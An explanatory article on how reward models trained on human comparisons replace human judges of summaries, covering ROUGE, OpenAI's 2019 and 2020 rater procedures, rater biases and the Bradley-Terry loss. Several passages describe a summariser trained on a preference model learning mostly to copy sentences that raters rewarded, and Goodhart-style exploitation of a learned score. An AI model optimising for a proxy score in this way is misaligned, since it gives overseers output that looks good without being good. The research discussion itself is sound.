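# Preference models as stand-ins for human judges of generated summaries

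## Why summaries are scored by a model instead of a person

A preference model, usually called a reward model in technical papers, is a language model that gives a text a single number that estimates how much people would like it. Developers train it on a large collection of human choices between pairs of texts. Researchers in automatic summarisation use it in place of human judges, mostly because people read slowly and have to be paid.

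A judge of summaries has to decide which summary of a text is better. For example, a woman posts on a wedding-planning forum on Reddit that she is going to look at dresses on Friday with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid that she will break down in the shop and that her mother-in-law will take it badly. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party can get things done. Another says only that she expects to cry like a baby and offend her mother-in-law.

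The summary about doubts covers more of the post but wrongly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses, while the summary about crying is accurate but misses most of what troubles her. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed this pair to seven raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, four preferred the summary about doubts and three preferred the one about crying. The researchers picked the pair from ten disputed ones to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it is harder than most. Neither group of raters misread anything. They disagreed about whether the error or the omission was worse, and there is no rule for weighing one against the other. There is no rule for the right length either, because it depends on what the reader wants the summary for.

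### What raters look for

Stiennon and colleagues also had raters grade single summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

- **Coherence** is how easy the summary is to understand by itself, for someone who has not read the post.
- **Coverage**, or informativeness, is how much of the important information the summary contains. It includes the purpose of the post, such as a request for advice.
- **Accuracy** is how well the statements in the summary match the post. One detail that the post does not contain, however small, limits the grade to 5.
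- **Overall quality** is how well the summary represents the post, with everything above taken into account and anything else the rater thinks important.

The grades can come apart. In another post, a 20-year-old with two jobs forgot to tell one boss when she was working at the other job. She got no shifts that week, and she asks how to make amends with a boss who frightens people. Raters graded several summaries of it:

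| Summary | Coherence | Coverage | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poster's own | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| The title of the post, unchanged | 7 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| From a summariser trained to imitate posters | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| From a summariser trained on human judgements | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The title is perfectly clear and accurate, but nearly useless. The imitating summariser was less accurate because it wrote that her boss had scheduled her for the wrong week, when she was not on the schedule at all. Across all the summarisers in the study, coverage correlated closely with the overall grade. Coherence was nearly always high, so it did little to distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

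### Two collections of documents

Both posts come from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, which holds about three million Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters. Stiennon and colleagues cut it down to 123,169 posts. They kept only posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so that differences in length would distort the results less. About two thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships, a rather narrow part of what people might want summarised.

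The CNN/DM dataset consists of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the highlights the two sites published beside them. It was the more common choice in the field, but it is less suited to training because copying the first three sentences of a news article already gives a strong summary. Copying does badly on Reddit posts, so Stiennon and colleagues trained on those and used the news articles to test whether the results carried over.

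In both datasets, the human-written summary that comes with a document serves as its reference summary.

### What human rating costs

Collecting careful human judgements at this scale takes an organisation. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour so that they had no incentive to rush. Its researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and discussed disagreements in video calls. The contractors spent thousands of hours making 64,832 comparisons, each recording which of two summaries of the same post a contractor thought was better.

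People would also have to repeat this work, because every change to a summariser produces new summaries that nobody has judged. Each of the same project's main training runs required judgments on a million summaries, about fifteen times the number of comparisons the contractors made over the whole project.

### Counting shared words

Researchers had a cheap substitute long before preference models. ROUGE, which dates from 2004, scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the reference summary for the woman with two jobs reads "I forgot to give my boss my schedule", and two summarisers produce these:

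- "I forgot to give my boss my notice"
- "My manager never got my hours from me"

ROUGE-1 counts single words. The sentence about notice shares seven of its eight words with the reference, so it scores 7/8, or 88 on a scale of 0 to 100. The sentence about hours shares only the word "my", twice, so it scores 2/8, or 25. All three sentences have eight words. When lengths differ, the usual version combines the share of the summary's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the summary. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and the scores become 6/7 and zero. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and the scores are 7/8 and 2/8 again.

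Every version of the calculation puts the false sentence about notice far ahead of the true sentence about hours. She was not resigning, but the calculation could not reveal the error because it does not use the post.

Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries of the same document, both from the same summariser, and checked how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the one a rater had chosen. Random guessing would match the rater half the time. They ran the same check on two cruder rules, choosing the longer summary and choosing the one that copies more from the document.

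| Source of the summaries | ROUGE | Longer | More copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller imitating summariser, Reddit | 57.7% | 54.4% | 58.0% |
| Larger imitating summariser, Reddit | 56.9% | 56.9% | 56.4% |
| Summariser trained on human judgements, Reddit | 49.9% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| Imitating summariser, news | 55.2% | 62.4% | 49.6% |

On Reddit posts, ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time when the summaries came from the imitating summarisers, no better than the crude rules. Agreement fell to about 50%, the level of chance, when the summaries came from a summariser trained on human judgements. Part of the fall is because those summaries are better, which makes choosing between them harder, and raters also agree with one another less often. But choosing the longer summary still did somewhat better than chance on the same material (each figure has a standard error of about two points,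 so the gap is only suggestive). ROUGE therefore stopped being useful on the best summariser in the comparison, where developers most need to tell a good summary from a slightly better one.

One reason for the failure is that people summarise the same text in very different words. *References Matter* (2025) used three datasets in which several people had summarised each document, and scored every human summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L scores were only about 25 to 29 out of 100, which is oddly low if human summaries are the standard. The choice of references also affected which summariser scored highest, so with a single reference per document, as in most datasets, two equally reasonable sets of references could easily produce different rankings.

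The reference summaries can also be poor. Raters in the 2020 study gave the CNN/DM highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Most of that difference comes from length, since the opening sentences are about 50% longer. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. Editors had written many of the highlights for readers who could already see the headline. A summariser that reproduced the highlights exactly, including their errors and omissions, would get a perfect ROUGE score.

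In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared automatic measures with human judgement on seven datasets from five domains, including legal and scientific documents of up to 27,000 words. Word-overlap scores had a weak or negative correlation with the human scores. Yet *References Matter* found that 79% of the recent summarisation papers it surveyed still used ROUGE, no doubt partly because it is free, quick and easy to reproduce.

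### One number for a document and its summary

A preference model takes a document and a summary of it and produces a single score, without needing a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a summariser by adding a final layer that outputs a score instead of the next word. They trained it on raters' comparisons until the summary a rater had chosen tended to score higher. The model can then score summaries that no rater has read, of documents that were not in the training data. Because its input includes the document, it can in principle detect the sort of mistake that ROUGE must miss, though this doesn't establish that its scores are trustworthy.

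Developers use the score in three ways, which require different degrees of accuracy. Measurement requires the least. To compare two summarisers, a developer has both summarise the same few thousand documents and compares their average scores. Individual scores can be inaccurate, but the comparison will still be right as long as the errors affect both summarisers equally.

In best-of-n selection, a summariser writes n summaries of one document and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with as many as 2,048 candidates per post, more than anyone would assign a person to read. The preference model's errors no longer average out here, because a summary it overrates is more likely to be kept.

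The most demanding use is training, in which the score determines how the summariser changes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that a model used for training and a metric used for measurement do essentially the same job, although the researchers who work on them seldom cite each other. For example, researchers in the 2010s used the ROUGE metric as a training signal, which led summarisers to produce text that contained the right words but was not fluent. Gehrmann connects this problem with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer who trains a summariser on a preference model's score and then reports the same score as evidence of quality faces the same problem.

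### What training does to a summariser

A summariser begins as a general language model, trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token. Fine-tuning continues that training on a narrower set of examples. For the imitating summarisers in the tables above, these were Reddit posts followed by the posters' own summaries. With each example, fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the human-written summary a little more probable.

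Training a model to imitate human summaries does not distinguish serious departures from the human text, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model towards careless summaries as well as careful ones, because posters wrote both.

Reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned summariser but no longer uses the human-written summaries. For each post, the summariser writes a summary, the preference model scores it as a whole, and the training algorithm changes the summariser's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grew as the summariser moved away from its starting point, partly to keep its summaries similar to those the preference model was trained on.

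When a model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on a preference model's scores, raters preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times as large that was trained to imitate human-written summaries. Some of the smaller model's lead came from writing longer summaries.

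## What the human comparisons record

A comparison records which summary a rater chose, but not why they chose it or how carefully they read. A preference model can therefore learn only what raters rewarded, which may differ from what they were instructed to reward. Two OpenAI projects, published a year apart, show how large this difference can be and how much work it takes to reduce it.

### Raters who rewarded copying

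For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues hired freelancers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, to read Reddit posts and news articles and pick the best of four summaries of each. They had first asked for grades from 1 to 10, but good raters often used the scale differently, and grades drifted as the summaries changed. Choosing is also faster. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a general study of how people judge quality, a comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and scoring against a rubric took 4.73, yet the comparisons better identified the higher-quality work.

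The raters' instructions were only a few lines long and did not mention copying. Raters were told that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense by itself, while a bad one includes information that is not in the text. They also learned from about 100 examples that the researchers had judged.

The researchers used 60,000 of these choices to train a preference model, and used its scores to train a summariser. Raters from the same pool then judged the results:

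| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained summariser beats the reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the document beat the reference summary | 97% | 89% |
| First three sentences beat the trained summariser | 55% | 60% |
| Trained summariser copies whole sentences | 71% | 98% |

The summariser had mostly learned to copy, although its results in the top row are far better than those of the people who wrote the reference summaries. Its summary of an article about a solar-powered plane stuck in China was two sentences from that article. It had some skill in choosing what to copy. Its summaries began with the post's first three words for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of those that opened with "hi", "okay" or something similar. However, the language model already skipped such openings before this training, so Ziegler and colleagues could not show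 that the preference model had learned anything more than to reward copying.

The researchers gave two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Before training, the language model copied some of the time, and raters chose the copied summaries because they were accurate, so training made copying more common. As far as accuracy goes, the raters were right to prefer copied text. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each summariser. The one that copied was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, while one trained to imitate the reference summaries was accurate in 8 and 19.

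Raters also preferred the opening sentences to summaries written by people, which accuracy does not explain. The other explanation is that checking for copying is a fast way to rate. A rater who recognises a sentence from the document knows it is accurate without considering whether it belongs in the summary. The researchers did not catch this in time because they collected choices while the summariser was still training, and Scale AI had to return each batch quickly. By the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, some of that rater's choices could already have been used.

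The raters were more clearly mistaken about Reddit posts than about news. On news, OpenAI's more thoroughly trained raters of 2020 also graded the opening sentences above the published highlights, so some of the preference was justified. On Reddit posts, the same 2020 raters judged copying to be poor, which makes the 97% in the table hard to defend. The reference summaries may account for part of the change, since the 2020 project discarded the shortest ones, which were usually bad. Ziegler and colleagues used the same pool of raters for training and evaluation, which hid the problem. They warned that the 96% could show only that the summariser had learned to please these raters.

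### How OpenAI changed the procedure

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, wanted raters to reward what the researchers wanted. They first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group.

New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

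The instructions ranked six criteria for summaries, from most to least important: representing the post well, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision, and matching the post's style. Raters learned to weigh these against one another through practice and feedback.

Before seeing the post, raters read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. Someone who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. For example, if a summary said only that the woman who was afraid of crying in the wedding-dress shop had doubts about trying on dresses, a rater might write that she was thinking of not going, and then find that the post didn't say this.

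Raters next read the post and marked their choice on a nine-point scale, from one summary being definitely better to the other being definitely better. Many choices were close. In a random sample of 5,000 of the project's comparisons, *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) found that raters had called one summary "definitely" better in 30% and only "possibly" better in 26%.

The researchers also stopped collecting choices during training. Instead, they sent raters a large batch, retrained the preference model on everything collected so far, and used the improved summarisers to produce material for later batches. This left time for checks. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters with one another. They also answered some questions themselves, showed raters where they had disagreed, and dismissed the weakest raters.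 Most batches repeated the same comparison between an imitating summariser and the reference summaries to detect shifts in the raters' standards, and the result stayed roughly constant.

### How often people agree

Agreement rates from the two projects are not directly comparable, because guessing gives 25% agreement with four summaries and 50% with two. The last column below rescales the rates so that 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect agreement.

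| Who is choosing | Summaries | Agreement | Above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: two researchers | 4 | 61% | 48% |
| 2019: two raters | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| 2019: a researcher and a rater | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| 2020: two researchers | 2 | 73% | 46% |
| 2020: a researcher and a rater | 2 | 77% | 54% |

The 2019 figures are for Reddit posts and come from an appendix. The paper's main text gives 46% for agreement between a researcher and a rater, apparently through a mix-up with the figure for two raters. With either figure, raters agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other.

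Researchers found the task about equally hard in both years, so the improvement came from the raters. By 2020, raters agreed with a researcher about as often as another researcher did. The rates were 77% for raters and 73% for researchers, with standard errors of two and four points, so the difference could be due to chance. In 2019, raters agreed with one another somewhat more than with the researchers. This could be because many raters shared a shortcut that the researchers did not use, but the sample is too small to be sure.

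Even careful people often disagree about which summary is better. In 2020, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same well-trained summariser, and about 80% of the time when one came from a summariser trained by imitation and the other was a reference summary. Agreement reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from details that one person noticed and another missed, and a rater working alone has nobody to point them out.

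Across the 2020 training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time. For pairs that enough raters had judged, taking the majority choice of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Using three raters triples the cost, and Stiennon and colleagues usually preferred to spend the money on new comparisons with one rater each.

Removing weak data generally made the preference model less accurate. Low-confidence choices were less useful for training than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the raters who agreed least with the others did not help either. Raters who hesitate or slip make errors in both directions, and over thousands of comparisons these largely cancel out. The problem in 2019 was different. A habit that many raters share, such as favouring copied sentences, biases comparisons in the same direction, so the model only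 learns the habit more thoroughly from more data.

High agreement with researchers does not rule out such a habit, because the researchers may share it. The task in 2020 was explicitly to produce summaries that the researchers themselves judged good. They trained the raters, which made the comparisons a better record of what a small team at OpenAI thought, but not necessarily of what readers in general want.

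### Who the raters were and what they read

Twenty-one of the raters answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 62% were women, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. Two thirds were under 40 and none was 60 or older. About 85% had a university degree. With so few respondents, the survey describes the raters only roughly.

Of the training posts, 54% came from a single forum, r/relationships, 13% from the general question forum r/AskReddit, and 7% from r/relationship_advice. Out of well over 100,000 posts, only 114 came from the cooking forum and 161 from the books forum. The researchers had removed long posts and tried to filter out those about suicide or graphic sex. The judges therefore typically compared two summaries of a short personal story whose writer wanted advice.

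A summary of a Reddit post that asks for advice fails to convey the post's purpose if it leaves out the request. News articles seldom ask their readers for anything, and when the same project had raters grade summaries of them, its instructions told the raters to give less weight to matching the purpose of the original. A preference model trained only on the Reddit comparisons learns from judgments made without that instruction.

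### What won the comparisons

Raters may not have followed the ranking of the six criteria. Hu and colleagues tested this on their 5,000 comparisons. They had GPT-4, a general language model, label each summary for features such as fluency and count its invented facts. Whenever a summary won, they counted each of its features as beating each feature of the losing summary, ignoring features that both summaries had. They then used a standard method for ranking players from match results to calculate each feature's strength.

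Matching the post's purpose ranked first, followed by clarity, matching the post's style, and fluency. Having no invented facts ranked seventh, although the instructions listed accuracy third and style last. Having many invented facts was the worst feature, and having two was also among the ten worst. Having one was in neither the top ten nor the bottom ten, so it seems to have made little difference to the outcome.

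In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a simpler calculation on the same project's Reddit data. For each feature, they counted how often the summary with more of it won and subtracted how often it lost. Converted into percentages, their results show that when only one of two summaries matched the purpose of the post, raters preferred it about 80% of the time. They preferred the summary with the smaller share of invented facts only about 52% of the time, barely above chance. They preferred the summary with fewer words that were not in the post about 58% of the time, a much weaker preference for copying than the one seen in 2019.

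These results do not prove that raters ignored accuracy. Both studies relied on a language model to find the invented facts, and in a check by Hu and colleagues the model was right 89% of the time. Its mistakes would make accuracy look less important than it was. The features also overlap, since clear and fluent summaries tend to be accurate. Still, both studies found, using different calculations, that small factual errors made raters only slightly less likely to prefer a summary. A preference model trained on these comparisons would therefore have received little training signal to penalise such errors.

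### Errors in confident text

Raters can overlook an error because they think it unimportant or fail to notice it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found evidence of both. They pooled results from news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked each text for ten types of error. Overall scores fell most when a model had refused to do the task, and much less when a text contained a false statement or misrepresented its source.

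Crowdworkers' error markings were also unreliable. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different request. These texts were irrelevant but no less accurate, yet crowdworkers marked them as less factual, apparently because a bad overall impression affected their other judgements.

Hosking and colleagues then had language models write in either an authoritative or a cautious tone, using instructions hidden from the crowdworkers. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors and misrepresentations in general, but missed more when the tone was authoritative and fewer when it was cautious. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts with an ordinary tone, while the crowdworkers counted more.

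Assertive texts also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The direction of cause is uncertain, because good texts may simply sound more assured. The researchers were also not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. Hosking and colleagues thought that training raters might reduce the problem, and their crowdworkers had far less training than OpenAI gave its raters in 2020. But the effect is a habit that raters share, so more data cannot remove it. If raters believe confident mistakes, a preference model trained on their comparisons will learn to score such mistakes highly.

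### How people judge newer summaries

The summarisers in these studies were weak by present standards, and their mistakes were easier to spot. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026. The documents included Chinese web novels, scientific papers and European laws. To qualify as raters, candidates had to grade 20 sets of summaries and match the grades already given by a specialist with a doctorate reasonably well on each of four qualities. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed.

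These raters ranked the human summary above any given model's summary between 66% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and the type of document. In a smaller test on 120 documents, which compared the human summaries with the average of the five models, the results for each quality were:

| Quality | Human summary preferred |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | 71% |
| Faithfulness to the source | 68% |
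| Conciseness | 49% |
| Coherence | 42% |

The models wrote more coherently, while people included more of what mattered and made fewer errors. An overall choice between summaries doesn't record these differences. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured machine summaries because raters who gave only an overall verdict were swayed by fluent writing. That is plausible, but their own raters clearly favoured the human summaries when they too gave an overall verdict. Scoring the four qualities separately may have made these raters more careful, or the selection test may have picked people who were already careful. The study cannot separate the two explanations. Who does the rating, and how, seems to affect which summaries raters prefer.

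Specialists also differ in their choices. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), headache specialists compared one expert-written summary of medical research with three from older language models. They ranked the expert's summary first in 52% of cases, about twice the 25% expected from guessing, and identified it as the human one in 64%. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 50 responses.

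Knowing who wrote a text can also change which version readers prefer. *LLM or Human?* (2026) gave readers three versions of a research abstract: one written by a person, one by a language model, and one by a person and then edited by a model. Among readers who knew which was which, 55% chose the edited version, while those who did not know showed no significant preference. If raters can tell where summaries came from, their comparisons may partly reflect their opinion of the writer, and a preference model cannot separate that from the quality of the text.

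## How comparisons become a single score

A comparison ranks two summaries of one document and gives no direct information about any others. To rank summaries that no rater has seen, a preference model needs a scale, which it has to learn from the results of these comparisons.

### From a summariser to a preference model

Stiennon and colleagues built their preference model from a fine-tuned summariser. The summariser represents the text it has processed as a list of numbers, with 2,048 numbers in the 1.3-billion-parameter version and 4,096 in the 6.7-billion-parameter version. Its last layer uses this list to calculate a value for each of about 50,000 tokens, and these values determine how likely each token is to come next.

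The preference model starts as a trained language model, with the final layer that predicts the next word replaced by a new one. The new layer multiplies each number it receives from the rest of the network by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. The weights start out random, so the first scores mean nothing. The rest of the network can already process posts and summaries, so it doesn't have to learn English from the raters' comparisons.

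Training then requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it gives each item a strength, which is a positive number. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A preference model's score is the logarithm of the strength, so it can be any number, positive or negative. In terms of scores, the rule becomes:

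P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r(x, A) is the score of summary A of document x, and sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that raters will choose A 69% of the time. Using the strengths, e^1.2 (about 3.32) and e^0.4 (about 1.49), gives the same probability, since 3.32/(3.32 + 1.49) is 0.69. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

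The loss measures how badly a prediction missed, and training tries to make it small:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.69, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, when the rater chooses A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, when the rater chooses B. The loss grows as the model becomes more confident in the wrong summary. If A's score had been 3 higher than B's, a choice of B would have produced a loss of about 3.05.

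### One training step

Suppose the rater chose B. The loss falls if B's score rises or A's score drops, and the pull on each score is proportional to the probability the model gave the losing summary, here 0.69. If the rater had chosen A, the pull would have been in the opposite direction and smaller, at 0.31, because the model already favored A. With B chosen, if training could change the scores directly and moved each by a tenth of 0.69, A would go from 1.2 to 1.13 and B from 0.4 to 0.47. The predicted chance of A would drop from 69% to 66%.

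Training changes the scores indirectly, by slightly adjusting the network's parameters, which also produce the scores of all other summaries. This lets the model score summaries that no rater has judged, but it can also lead the model to reward the wrong feature. If a rater preferred summary B to summary A, and B was both more accurate and longer, the comparison does not show which difference mattered. Training on it may raise the scores of accurate summaries, long ones, or both. Only comparisons in which the shorter summary was more accurate can separate the two.

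Each training step averaged the corrections from 64 comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues went through the data only once, in about a thousand steps. Ziegler and colleagues had also used a single pass, to keep their model from fitting the quirks of a small set of human choices. The random starting weights and the order of the comparisons also affected the finished model, so Stiennon and colleagues trained between three and ten versions and kept the one that did best on separate comparisons that raters had judged confidently.

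When raters disagree, the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability matches the split in their votes. If a model had only the four-to-three vote on the wedding-dress post to fit, its best prediction would be 4/7, or 57%, which means a score gap of 0.29. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two more extreme examples from the same project. Raters split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip, so the best fit would give both the same score. On a post about dating a married man, they voted 22 to 0. A unanimous vote has no best gap, because widening the gap always lowers the loss. In practice the gap stays finite, since training stops after one pass and the parameters also have to fit thousands of other comparisons. Most comparisons had only one vote, so the model has to use similar pairs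 to infer how raters would split.

### Why a 2 on one document may not beat a 1 on another

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two summaries of the same document. Adding 5 to the score of every summary of the wedding-dress post would leave every gap, prediction and loss unchanged. More generally, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any amount C(x) that depends only on the document x produces an equally good model. Nothing in training therefore puts the scores for different documents on the same scale. If summaries of two different posts score 2 and 1, the one that scores 2 may be the worse summary.

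Stiennon and colleagues partly solved this problem by shifting all scores by the same amount after training, so that the reference summaries averaged zero. A positive score then suggests that a summary is better than a typical reference summary, but a single shift cannot correct offsets that differ from post to post.

Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on summaries from the original language model, which kept the scale steady each time they retrained. However, stretching or shrinking the scale changes the probability a gap stands for. If a developer halves all the scores, a gap of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring summary falls from 69% to 60%.

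Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine the scores of several preference models, which makes little sense if each model shifts its scores for a document by a different amount. They therefore added a penalty to the loss, a small multiple of (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))². Scores of 6 and 4 incur a large penalty and scores of 1 and −1 incur none, although both pairs differ by 2. The penalty centres each document's scores near zero, so the models end up with roughly the same zero point.

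Even with the penalty, scores do not make quality comparable between documents. If both summaries of one post are excellent and both summaries of another are poor, the penalty pulls the scores of both pairs towards zero. The score then indicates how good a summary is relative to the kind of summaries that raters compared for such a document.

For anyone who averages scores, the important question is whether the summarisers worked on the same documents. The invented scores below are for two summarisers and three posts:

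| | Summariser A | Summariser B | Gap | Predicted chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | +0.8 | 69% |
| Post 2 | 3.9 | 3.5 | +0.4 | 60% |
| Post 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 5% |
| Average | 0.87 | 1.47 | −0.6 | 45% |

Because A and B both summarised all three posts, each post's offset cancels out when we subtract one average from the other. If the developer had scored A only on posts 1 and 2, and B only on posts 1 and 3, the averages would be 2.55 and 0.45, a lead of 2.1 for A. A's actual lead over B on posts 1 and 2 is 0.6. The other 1.5 comes from the choice of posts and may be due only to a high offset on post 2.

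Averaging scores and counting wins can favor different systems, even on the same documents. For example, system A scores higher than system B on two of three posts, but its average is lower because one of its summaries is very bad. To estimate how often raters would prefer A, a developer should calculate the probability for each post and then average the results, which gives 45%. Converting the average gap of −0.6 directly into a probability would wrongly give 35%. Counting wins is safer than averaging raw scores when a few extreme scores may be errors, but it gives a narrow win the same weight as a very large loss.

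Stiennon and colleagues compared average scores across posts. The reference summaries they had discarded, mainly because of their length, scored more than 0.5 lower on average than the ones they had kept. They inferred that raters would be about 1.6 times less likely to prefer the discarded summaries, since e^0.5 is about 1.6. But the discarded summaries belonged to different posts from the kept ones. The calculation is sound only if the posts' offsets have the same average in both groups, and posts whose authors wrote very short summaries may differ from the rest. A fixed threshold, such as publishing every summary that scores above 1, has the same weakness.

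Raters could in principle supply the missing information by comparing answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the theory allows this. They also show, under assumptions about how quality varies, that such comparisons produce larger differences in quality, which raters can judge more consistently. For summaries, though, a rater would have to read two documents and decide which one got the better summary. That takes more work, and the question is less natural.

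### Learning from ratings and from choices among four

A model can also learn from grades that raters give to single summaries. Grades put summaries of all documents on one scale, which removes the offset problem if raters use the scale the same way for every document.

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues drew on existing ratings of 2,500 summaries. The summaries covered 500 articles from the CNN/DM dataset, with four machine-written summaries and the reference summary for each article. Five crowdworkers had graded the overall quality of each summary as −1, 0 or 1, and the researchers used the average grade.

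One set of models learned to predict the average human grade, with squared error as the loss. Another set learned from comparisons derived from the grades, ten pairs per article, with the Bradley-Terry loss. The best model of each kind used BERT, an early language model from Google, to represent the texts. The rank correlation with the human grades was 0.487 for the model trained on grades and 0.505 for the one trained on comparisons, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The three main versions of ROUGE had correlations between 0.26 and 0.29, even though they used reference summaries and the trained models did not.

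The comparison loss did slightly better with all six designs tested, which the researchers attributed to its focus on getting the order right. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of loss. When the same scoring network used older text representations, correlations were only 0.31 to 0.35.

Böhm and colleagues then used the learned score to train summarisers. In their cleanest test, they trained an existing summariser, which selects and rephrases sentences, with the learned score instead of ROUGE. Three readers graded summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The average grade rose from 1.75 to 2.20, while the ROUGE scores fell. The test was small, and the new version also limited summary length, but the result was early evidence that a few thousand human judgements could provide a better training signal than word overlap.

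At about the same time, Ziegler and colleagues had each rater choose the best of four summaries. Raters spend most of their effort reading the document, so choosing among four summaries makes better use of that effort than choosing between two. Their loss extends the Bradley-Terry rule to four options, so the probability of choosing a summary is its strength divided by the sum of all four strengths. With scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.5, the probabilities are about 52%, 23%, 16% and 9%. If a rater chooses the first summary, we learn that it beat the other three but not how those three rank. Adding the same amount to all four scores doesn't change the probabilities, so this version has the offset problem too.

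The formula assumes that adding options never changes the odds between two summaries. In this example, the odds between the first two summaries are still 52 to 23, the same ratio as 69 to 31.

### What a single number leaves out

A low score does not show what is wrong with a summary. An inaccurate summary and an incomplete one, like the pair for the wedding-dress post, could get nearly the same score. A developer who cares more about accuracy than the raters did cannot work out a summary's accuracy from its score, because training combined the qualities into one number.

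Sometimes no set of scores can match raters' choices. Suppose raters prefer summary A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it covers more, and C to A because it is easier to read. A would then need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that such cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons.

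A model still produces scores when raters' choices form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the target of training is then the closest possible fit, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If raters make each choice in the cycle 70% of the time and see all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If they see A and B together more often than the other pairs, A moves to the top and B to the bottom, with C in between. The ranking would then reflect which comparisons the researchers happened to collect. In the 2020 data from Stiennon and colleagues, about 44% of comparisons involved a reference summary and about 41% involved two summaries from the same summariser.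 The researchers say that they had no systematic plan for this mix.

The single score also hides disagreement among raters. A small gap between two summaries' scores may mean that everyone found them about equally good, or that half the raters strongly preferred one and half the other. The training loss uses only which summary won, so choices that raters marked "definitely better" and "possibly better" count the same. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, identifying the different types of rater requires rankings of three or more texts rather than choices between two.

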